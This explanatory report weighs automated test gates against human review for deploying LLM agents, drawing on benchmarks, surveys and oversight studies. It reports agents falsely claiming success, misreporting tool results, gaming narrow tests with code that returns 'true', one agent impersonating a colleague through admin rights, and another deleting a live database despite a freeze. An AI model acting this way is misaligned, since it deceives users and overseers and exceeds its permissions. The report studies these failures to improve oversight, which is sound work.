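# Automated tests and accuracy thresholds versus human review in deciding when to deploy LLM agents

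## Agents, their errors, and two ways of checking them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM given a task with several steps and tools to carry it out, such as a database search, a file editor or a payment system. It picks a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it treats the task as finished. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare testing a bare model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. They add that ordinary software testing assumes fixed behaviour, whereas an agent may act differently on two runs of the same task.

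An organisation that wants to use an agent has to decide what evidence is enough to let it act. It can have people check the agent's work, or it can require the agent to first pass a large set of automated tests at a fixed accuracy, and add a new check or rule after each failure. Most organisations do some of both, so the practical disagreement is over which should determine whether the agent is deployed.

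Suppose an insurer uses an agent to answer questions about policies and pay refunds. The agent handles 10,000 requests a month and makes a subtle error in 1% of them. That is 100 errors a month, or a little over three among the roughly 330 requests it handles each day. Some of the benchmark results below show higher error rates.

### How an agent's errors differ from a chatbot's

An agent can use its own wrong answer as the input to its next step, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer goes to a user, who may or may not believe it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all the steps of a twenty-step task right only about 82% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so this figure is only a rough guide.

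Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how errors build up over long editing jobs in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields, asked them to make an edit and then reverse it, and repeated this for ten round trips. A perfect model would return the original document. The three best models of the time lost about 25% of the content on average after twenty edits, mostly through sparse but severe errors. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the 25% is probably out of date. The finding that short tests can miss large differences between models may hold up longer. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty.

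Errors also tend to start well before they are visible in the result. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues used an LLM to read the runs, which is a reason for some caution, and a sample of only failed runs can't show how often agents fail.

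In one reported run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The second large difference from a chatbot is that agents change records, and some of those changes last. The account, for example, kept its new name after the run ended. Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier point does not reverse a refund, and Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored in this way can issue the same payment again. By their count, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

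An agent's closing message may also not match what the agent did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, the transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted how often agents claimed success on tasks they had failed, using 9,876 runs of a simulated customer-service benchmark in which a program compares the final database with the correct one. In the airline and retail tasks, just under half of all failed runs ended with the agent telling the customer that the job was done. Across the whole benchmark, this happened in 616 runs, or about 6%. In the telecom tasks, it happened in only 3% of failed runs. Advani suspects this is because the simulated customer could check the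 state of things independently, but this remains a guess because it rests on one such domain and 15 cases.

Later agents still falsely claim success, at least in robotics. In *RUIBench* (2026), a November benchmark in which coding agents control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended in a claim of completion. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again. A fresh model, shown only the final images that the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. So the agents usually already had evidence that they had failed, much as in the runs that Wang and colleagues traced.

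### Obvious and subtle hallucinations

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. For agents, the term also covers actions. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes fabricated or misjudged behaviour that can arise at any stage of an agent's work and often continues across several steps. *AgentHallu* (2026) classifies hallucinations by whether they arise in planning, retrieval, reasoning, interaction with the user, or tool use. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, uses narrower labels. An agent may give a tool an invented account number or date (parameter hallucination), report a step that does not appear in its record (action hallucination), or claim to have finished a task when the evidence shows otherwise (outcome hallucination).

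For someone deciding how to check an agent, the more useful line runs between the obvious and the subtle. A subtle hallucination reads as plausible, and only a comparison with a source will expose it. At the insurer the difference might look like this:

| Error | Obvious form | Subtle form | What exposes the subtle form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | A $50,000 deductible on a phone policy | A $500 deductible where the policy has $250 | The customer's own policy |
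| False citation | "Section 94" of a policy with twelve sections | Section 7.2, which exists but concerns something else | The text of section 7.2 |
| Missing fact | A reply that breaks off halfway through the exclusions | "You are covered for water damage", with no mention that slow leaks are excluded | The list of exclusions |
| Misreported tool result | A cheerful confirmation followed by a raw error code | "Your $80 refund is on its way", after the payment system returned an error | The payment record |

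The omission counts here because it makes the answer false as the customer will understand it. Misreported tool results are often half true, which makes them harder to spot. In one run from *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for agents that talk to customers aloud, the agent changed the address on a customer's profile and then falsely claimed to have changed the delivery address on the orders. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), which catalogues risky agent behaviour, an upload tool returns three successes and two failures, and the agent reports all five files as uploaded.

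The wording in the third column does not reveal the error. A reviewer who sees only the message has no record to compare it with. Even with the record open, people miss some of these errors because they tend to trust fluent answers.

### What a person checks, and when

"Human review" covers at least two jobs. In output review, a person reads what the agent produced before anyone uses it. For example, a member of the insurer's staff reads the drafted reply about water damage and then sends it. In action approval, a person permits or refuses a single step, such as an $80 refund, before the agent takes it.

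People in the two jobs catch different errors. The person approving the refund sees an amount and an account, but may never see the wrong answer about coverage that prompted the customer to request it. The person reading the closing message can correct the message, but can't stop a payment the agent has already sent to the wrong account.

When a check happens is separate from whether a person or a program does it. Experts can grade an agent's trial runs months before a customer uses it, and a few lines of code can block any live refund above a set limit. Still, tests mostly happen before deployment and human checks mostly happen during use, and arguments about "humans or tests" tend to confuse the two distinctions.

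Under any arrangement, some errors, called escaped errors, will pass every check and reach use. Suppose the insurer's staff read all 10,000 replies and flag 60 of the 100 bad ones. Their catch rate is 60%, and 40 errors escape. If they also wrongly flag 5% of the good replies, their false alarm rate is 5%, which produces 495 false alarms, or about eight for each error caught. When errors are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught errors, whether the checker is human or automated.

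### One test, from case to gate

In automated testing, a test case gives an agent a situation to handle and includes an answer key, which is the record of correct results. Suppose a customer has paid the $80 March premium twice and wants one payment back. The insurer's engineers set up a practice database containing both payments and write down what counts as a pass: the agent verifies the customer's identity, exactly one refund of $80 appears on the right account, and the closing message gives the same amount.

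Each attempt by the agent is a trial. Because the agent's behaviour varies, the engineers run the case several times, and the agent might pass four trials out of five. The grader is whatever determines whether a trial passed. A short program can look up the refund in the database, but judging whether the message was clear may take a person or a second language model (an LLM judge). Anthropic outlines a similar refund test, in which code inspects the final records and a model scores the conversation.

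A few hundred such cases, covering refunds, cancellations and questions about coverage, make a test suite. The accuracy threshold is the pass rate the agent must reach, say 98%, and the release gate is the step that blocks a new version that falls short. When a customer runs into an unforeseen failure, the engineers can add it to the suite. If they keep the case after the agent starts passing it, to check that it still does, it is a regression test.

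Someone has to choose the threshold, because the tests don't determine it. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) distinguish a metric, which yields a number, from a criterion, which sets what number is good enough, and point out that setting the criterion is a decision about values. The insurer's 98% threshold counts a botched $5,000 refund and a slightly wrong deductible equally unless someone decides otherwise. An agent that makes subtle errors in 1% of requests could also meet that threshold and still make its hundred errors a month.

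### What teams did in 2025, and since

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked people who build agents how they check them. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and six with pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of those who answered the evaluation question, 74% relied on human evaluation, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Respondents could pick more than one method, and 39% combined LLM judges with human checking. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 75% had no formal benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected results). Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users.

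These figures are often quoted without their sample sizes, which are small. Only 31 people answered the evaluation question, so the 74% represents 23 people, and sampling error alone gives it a margin of roughly 15 points either way. The 75% represents 15 teams. The interviews began in the researchers' professional network and lean towards the Americas. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

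"Human evaluation" in this survey covers experts who grade answers during development, staff who verify outputs in use, and engineers who approve an agent's recommendations before carrying them out. The 74% figure is therefore not evidence that teams compared human review with tests and chose human review, and often they had no tests to choose. Teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data, and teams that customised their agent for each client found a standard benchmark infeasible. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, learned of mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients. It had an LLM judge score each response, sent the low-confidence ones to experts, and randomly sampled the rest.

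Other evidence from the period is consistent with this. van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025 and found that informal "vibe checks" were common. They also cite an earlier study of Microsoft teams, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort. LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Of these, 52.4% ran tests on prepared sets before release and 37.3% evaluated agents in live use. Among organisations that did any evaluation, human review was more common (59.8%) than LLM judges (53.3%). The share using LLM judges is close to the 52% that Pan and colleagues found in their much smaller group, but the share using human review is well below their 74%.

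In a May and June 2026 survey by the software companies Notion and Vercel and the investment firm Amplify, 90% of respondents using agents let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier. Of those using agents, 65% allowed this with a human in the loop, and 25% gave their agents full autonomy. Human approval was the most common control, at 73%. The survey collected 1,053 responses, mostly from people who build with AI.

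The most recent survey, reported by Plumb (2026) in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, addresses almost exactly the question of this report. It covers 140 readers and panel members of the news site VentureBeat, who answered in August. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone, and another 24% were building towards it. The combined 56% was down from 75% in July. A fall that large in one month, between two separate groups of volunteers, probably partly reflects who happened to answer, although the fall also appeared among senior buyers alone. Of the organisations that test before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or LLM feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Because one such failure was enough to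 count, the figure is a poor guide to how often agents that pass their tests go wrong.

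## Three views of what should decide that an agent may be used

Many organisations in Plumb's survey had agents that passed their tests and then failed in front of customers. Such organisations could conclude that a person should have been checking the work, that the tests were too few or too easy, or that no single method would have caught everything. Each view has serious defenders, who disagree more about what to do about the failures than about how agents fail.

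### The case for human review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people have to supervise agents while the agents work. An agent's mistakes can be costly or impossible to undo, they say, and reading the finished output doesn't reliably reveal them. Testing beforehand can't reveal them all either, because agents are meant to work without anyone specifying their steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. They add that thorough tests of multi-step behaviour cost far more than tests of single answers, and that most deployers can't afford reliable coverage.

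Supporters of testing can partly answer the point about lists. The insurer's refund test specifies the right result, one refund of $80 on the right account, and any other result fails, so the engineers don't have to list the ways a refund can go wrong. But they still have to think of each situation to test, and customers will bring situations that nobody thought of. The point about lists is therefore stronger for unforeseen situations than for unforeseen errors.

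Few defenders of human review rate its current practice as poorly as Mitchell and colleagues do. Users approve so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them. Their skills also fade with disuse. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less ready its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour plans that are easy to approve. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

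They would redesign the reviewer's job. At the insurer, a reviewer might write down whether a customer's water damage is covered before seeing the agent's draft, so that the draft can't sway the judgement. The agent would pay small refunds on its own but need approval for large ones. Programs would check whatever needs no judgement. Managers would plant known errors in the drafts and give reviewers who missed them a break or more training. Staff would also handle some requests without the agent to keep up their skills, and reviewers would have no volume targets.

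Mitchell and colleagues concede that tracking reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance. Much of the design draws on earlier research into automation, but they haven't tested the full design on people who supervise agents.

They also answer three objections: that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply to the first that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes an action that the user has to authorise. They don't consider the objection that a good enough test suite could replace the reviewer, and their case against relying on tests is the short argument about lists and cost.

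### Who answers for the agent

Another argument for review concerns responsibility. If the insurer's agent wrongly tells a customer that a leak isn't covered, someone owes that customer an explanation. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report the usual philosophical view that machines can't be moral agents, so a human being must be responsible for acting on what machines produce. The responsibility gap is the danger that no human can properly be held responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

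*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this to software that machines write, review and test, and adds that people make more careful choices before a release if they expect to have to justify it. One of its examples, however, suggests that this doesn't require a reviewer. A coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The vendor's chief executive publicly called this unacceptable, and the company separated test data from live data, improved its ability to undo changes, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The chief executive answered for the agent without having reviewed the deletion, and none of the three remedies added a reviewer.

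Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that a person can answer for an agent without reviewing each of its actions. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so she writes down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. Afterwards she reads through what it did and revises the rules.

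Suppose the agent has turned down a student's requests for supervision all week. Each refusal looked reasonable, and only the pattern shows that the student has lost access to a supervisor. The head of the group owes the student an explanation even if her rules were sensible and she couldn't have foreseen the result, because she had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this strict answerability. They separate it from blame, which depends on how good her explanation is. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that taking precautions beforehand is already a way of responding to those reasons.

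This account requires someone to read the records of what the agent did, so an organisation could not rely on a test score alone. Baum and colleagues would postpone the use of any high-risk agent that nobody can inspect properly. Their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, so an insurer, where many people share the responsibility, would need an extension that they don't supply.

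Sparrow and Flenady also raise the opposite injustice, in which people are blamed for things they couldn't control. A reviewer who must approve 330 replies a day may be in that position. Adding a reviewer gives the organisation someone to hold responsible for each decision, but the argument from responsibility only works if that person has the time and information to change the decision.

### The case for tests

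No single source sets out the whole case for letting tests decide, but its supporters' arguments fit together as follows:

1. Agents make subtle errors.
2. Human reviewers miss many of these errors.
3. Tests with known answers measure how often the agent makes them.
4. A threshold turns the measurement into a decision.
5. Failed tests show what to fix, and engineers can run the tests again after fixing it.

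On this view, an agent should go into use when it passes its tests, even if no person has signed off on its work.

Some people who might not accept the conclusion support the claim about reviewers. For example, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally can't do the jobs those policies assign to them.

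StrongDM, which sells access-management and security software, goes furthest in replacing human review with tests. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team there whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The team first used ordinary tests, but its agents learned to pass narrow ones with code that just returned "true". It then switched to scenarios, which describe a user's whole task, and often kept them outside the codebase. An LLM judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

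To run enough scenarios, the team built working copies of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them, including failures that would be too dangerous to try on the real services. McCarthy says that such copies were always possible to build but weren't affordable until agents could write them. This contradicts Mitchell and colleagues on cost, at least for a team like this one. But the team also recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use. For its three founding engineers, that comes to about $750,000 over 250 working days, although this covers writing the software as well as testing it. The post shows that a company works this way, but not how well the approach works, because McCarthy gives no satisfaction score, pass mark or count of failures after release.

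*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) gives more detail about a smaller case, an internal marketing assistant made of several agents. Each new version had to complete at least 80% of tasks, keep track of context in 90% of research conversations, pass 95% of safety tests and cite sources in 80% of the answers that needed them. At least 95% of responses also had to arrive within 15 seconds. A version that met every threshold went forward. One that fell far below any threshold was rejected automatically, and engineers decided on the rest.

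Over four weeks and 38 runs, while the suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, the gate rejected two versions. Without the citation measure, both would have gone forward. But the measure only records whether an answer shows some sign of a source, so at the insurer, an answer that cites section 7.2 for something that section doesn't cover could still count as a success.

Supporters of test gates still need people, but earlier in the process. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) argues that human review becomes expensive, slow and inconsistent when it must cover every transcript, tool call and version. It proposes that experts instead set the goals, scoring rules and context before the automated tests begin. Their work then affects every later run, not just the replies they would have had time to approve.

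Tests are also easy to repeat. When the insurer's supplier replaces the underlying model, a year of approved replies is weak evidence of how the new model will behave, but engineers can run the same few hundred cases on it overnight. Anthropic observes that when a stronger model comes out, teams with automated tests can upgrade in days, while others face weeks of testing. Retesting matters because a stronger model can break a working agent. Pan and colleagues found teams running old models alongside new ones for that reason.

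### The case for combining methods

Anthropic's guide recommends combining automated tests, monitoring of live use and periodic human review. It compares them to the Swiss cheese model in safety engineering, in which each slice has holes but the next slice covers some of them. Automated tests can run on every change without affecting customers, but they create false confidence if the cases don't resemble real use. Monitoring shows what customers do, but it catches problems only after they have reached customers. People reading transcripts notice subtle problems that automated checks miss, but they get tired and can't read everything.

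Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, takes a version of this view in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA holds that humans must remain accountable, but that continuous oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. It therefore recommends tests before deployment, human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, a gradual rollout and continued monitoring. It also recommends that organisations audit human oversight, for example by tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

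*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that organisations can relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. The insurer might require human approval for every refund in the first month, then only for those above $500 once the agent's record is good enough.

Combining methods works best when they miss different errors. Suppose an automated check on live replies misses 30 of the insurer's 100 monthly errors, and reviewers working alone would miss 40. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, both will miss about 12 errors. If the reviewers miss every error that the automated check misses, 30 go uncaught and the reviewers add nothing. Subtle hallucinations make the second outcome more likely, because fluent wording can mislead both an LLM judge and a person. Better tests may also weaken human review. If Mitchell and colleagues are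 right about the irony of automation, reviewers will have fewer errors to find and less practice at finding them.

Advice to combine automated tests with human review also doesn't specify when an organisation should deploy an agent. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with keeping a "human in the loop", which doesn't specify what the human is for. It contrasts "complex cases go to a human" with an instruction to escalate when the agent can't reliably determine what the customer needs. Under the second rule, the reviewer knows what to find out.

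Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a more exact rule, which tests the agent and its reviewers as one system. An organisation sets a reliability target, then looks for the cheapest way of sharing work between the agent and people that meets it. In the simplest arrangement, the agent states its confidence in each result, and people review the results below some cut-off. The reliability of the whole system is then

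R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The organisation chooses the cut-off on one set of cases and confirms it on another. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the statistical estimate for R meets the target.

Suppose the insurer wants 99.5% of its replies to be right, which allows 50 errors a month. It sends the 2,000 least confident replies to staff, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. The 8,000 unreviewed replies contain the other 30, so staff can miss at most 20 of the 70. They must therefore catch about 71% of the errors they review, even if they introduce none of their own. At the 60% catch rate assumed earlier, they would miss 28, leaving 58 errors in total, which is above the limit of 50.

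Chatrath and colleagues, who work mainly at the data company Scale AI, tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. A test score for the agent alone would not have shown this difference. A system that only just met the target would still get almost a quarter of the audits wrong. Chatrath and colleagues also assumed the human reviewers' success rate rather than measuring it, so the result depends on how well people review, which defenders of review and defenders of tests dispute.

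### Which premises the opponents reject

Nobody in this debate denies that agents make subtle errors. Mitchell and colleagues also accept that reviewers miss many of them today, but they wouldn't give up on reviewers, because better working conditions might raise the catch rate. Many practitioners seem to trust reviewers already. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and they suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice. But they recorded what teams do and didn't measure how many errors people caught.

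The claim that tests measure the error rate attracts the most opposition. Mitchell and colleagues reject it because of unforeseen situations and cost. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), a critique of StrongDM, objects that the same kind of model writes the software and judges it, so the judge may have the same blind spots as the writer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives this worry some support. Without the company's policy document, even its strongest LLM judge missed more than half of a set of errors that arose where agents change records. But the paper proposes another automated check as the remedy, one that looks directly at the record of changes. Its objection is to relying on LLM judges, so a test gate that uses them sparingly could withstand it.

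Stanford Law School also rejects letting a test score decide whether software is deployed. A vendor can truthfully tell a customer that its software exceeded the satisfaction threshold, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score. Maiorano, for example, set the marketing assistant's threshold at 80% to leave room for development, although the assistant had been completing about 92–95% of its test tasks before the study. That threshold is a reasonable way to notice that a new version has become much worse, but it doesn't show that users can tolerate one failure in five. The gate also rejected a version automatically only if it passed less than 66.5% of its safety tests, so a version that failed three in ten would have gone to the engineers for a decision.

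hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), a practitioner's guide, qualifies the claim that failures show what to fix. Someone has to read the raw records first. If users complain of "lag" and an LLM files the complaints under "performance issues", the team may never learn that slow responses are the problem. StrongDM's early tests raise another difficulty, since an agent can "fix" a failure by satisfying the test and nothing else.

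Defenders of combined methods can accept weaker versions of all five premises, but they reject an unstated sixth premise, that one kind of evidence should be enough. A supporter of test gates can reply that an organisation with several kinds of evidence still needs a rule for when they conflict. For example, if the insurer's agent scores 99% but an experienced claims handler thinks its answers on water damage are unsafe, "use both" doesn't determine whether the agent goes live.

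### Facts that would move the disagreement

The case for replacing reviewers depends largely on how many subtle errors they catch, both as they work now and under the conditions that Mitchell and colleagues propose. If the redesigned job lets reviewers catch a high share of these errors at a bearable cost, the case is much weaker. If they still catch few, human review of every output mostly adds delay and a person to blame when something goes wrong.

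Supporters of tests have to show that ordinary organisations, not just software companies with large model budgets, can build test cases that resemble their real work. It would also help to know why agents that pass their tests fail later. Some fail in situations no test covered, which supports Mitchell and colleagues. Others fail in situations a test did cover, because the answer key was wrong or the grader passed a bad result. Better tests could prevent these failures. Plumb's 61% doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

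Testing and repair improve the agent if fixing failed cases also reduces errors on new ones. But if the fixes only raise the score on the old cases, the threshold becomes less informative each time the team repeats the cycle.

When automated checks are combined with human review, the most useful number may be the overlap between the errors each misses. An organisation could estimate it by testing both on the same set of known errors. A small overlap would justify paying for both, but if the overlap were large, the insurer should spend the money on a different kind of check, such as a program that compares each stated deductible with the customer's policy.

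## Why human reviewers miss subtle errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that resembles the insurer's situation. They asked 20 primary care physicians to edit and send AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. According to the figures in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Yet 90% of the group called the drafts trustworthy.

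If the insurer's staff caught 30% of the 100 subtle errors a month, half the rate assumed in the earlier examples, they would miss 70, but the insurer's 99.5% target allows only 50.

The experiment was small, with only twenty physicians and four errors, and catch rates in other experiments range from 14% to 83%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in what the reviewers were checking and how they checked it.

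### Deferring to a suggestion

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The clearest estimate of its size in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

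Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of these cases wrong. The effect may be larger or smaller in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems and the ratings had no consequences for patients.

People can also check less carefully when a machine raises no alarm. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Working alone, the readers typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, but with the AI they found only 39%.

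This is a problem for combining automated checks with human review. In the earlier example, reviewers with a 60% catch rate missed 12 of the 30 errors that an automated check let through. If the reviewers could see which replies the check flagged, and their catch rate on the unflagged ones fell in the same proportion as the breast-screening readers' did, it would drop to about 33% and they would miss 20. That number is only an illustration, because the breast-screening study was small and had an unusually high share of AI mistakes. The insurer could avoid the problem by hiding the flags until the reviewer has decided.

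Some of this deference has little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. Training doesn't reliably prevent deference. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. But every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

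Physicians don't always defer to a model, however. In a trial of 50 physicians working through difficult cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Those with access evidently didn't just copy its answers. The trial didn't measure why, but they may have asked the model poor questions or been reluctant to abandon a first impression.

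### Working from a draft

A person editing a draft may also be subject to anchoring, where the first answer they see pulls their own towards it. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand, then took an hour's break and edited a language model's drafts for the same cases. On a 0-to-1 scale of shared wording, their edited notes scored 0.83 against the model's drafts and 0.69 against the notes they had written themselves.

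This is weak evidence of anchoring, since anyone who edits a text leaves most of its words in place. Anchoring is a problem when the draft is wrong, but staying close to the draft did little harm here. Independent physicians, who didn't know how each note had been produced, rated the unedited drafts slightly more correct than the edited notes, and both more correct than the handwritten ones.

The physicians in Biro's study are a clearer example of that. At least 65% of them missed each error, but no more than 45% sent any one faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least four of the 20 physicians changed something else in the draft and sent the mistake anyway. Their edits would have reassured a manager who took editing as a sign of careful review.

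Omissions are especially hard to catch in a draft, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, traced errors through medical notes that physicians had dictated. In one, the physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain, but the software left out "as needed". Neither the professional who edited the note nor the physician who signed it restored the phrase. The note still read like an ordinary prescription, but it was for more opioids than the physician intended. The insurer's reply about water damage has the same fault, because it leaves out slow leaks.

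### Small errors in fluent text

Many people suspect that a fluent, confident style makes readers think a text is accurate. Sánchez calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The experiments on hallucinations mostly vary the size of the error rather than the style of the text.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues showed each of 419 people recruited online 18 answers to general questions. Six answers were true, six contained a minor hallucination and six contained a major one. In one example, the true answer gave a colour as white, the minor hallucination changed it to pale violet, and the major one changed it to neon green and called it a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Without a warning, participants identified 48% of the major hallucinations but only 25% of the minor ones.

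Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale, and either of the two lowest ratings counted as spotting the error, so someone rating at random would have "spotted" 40%. A score of 25% suggests that people tended to believe the minor hallucinations rather than being unsure about them. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the participants were not specialists. But better models probably don't make errors easier to spot, because the errors they still make are less likely to be obvious.

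Specialists show a similar pattern. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored every video alone. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and were told to verify them because the system could be wrong. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to use in the analysis.

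The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's reasonable scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% that were three points off and 55% that were four points off. Scoring teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, more so than checking whether a deductible is correct, and the experts' own scores agreed only moderately, so some of their "misses" may have been differences in judgement.

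At the insurer, the experts' two rates would produce 990 false alarms a month, or more than 22 for every error caught.

Reviewers sometimes miss an error because they don't know enough about the subject. One of the videos placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the error when they scored the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. The AI system caught it. A second or third reviewer with the same gap would not have helped.

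### Losing attention

The largest recent test of human approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

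Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

These figures may not apply directly to the insurer, for several reasons. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so a destructive command would not have damaged anything they owned. They were approving actions, not reviewing output. Anthropic sells the alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and published the results to explain why it was making that check the default. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and the testers who reach 50 requests may be those who click through them quickly.

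Still, the fall is unsurprising in people who approve a long series of harmless requests. The commands were meant to be obvious, so the same people probably wouldn't do much better on subtle ones.

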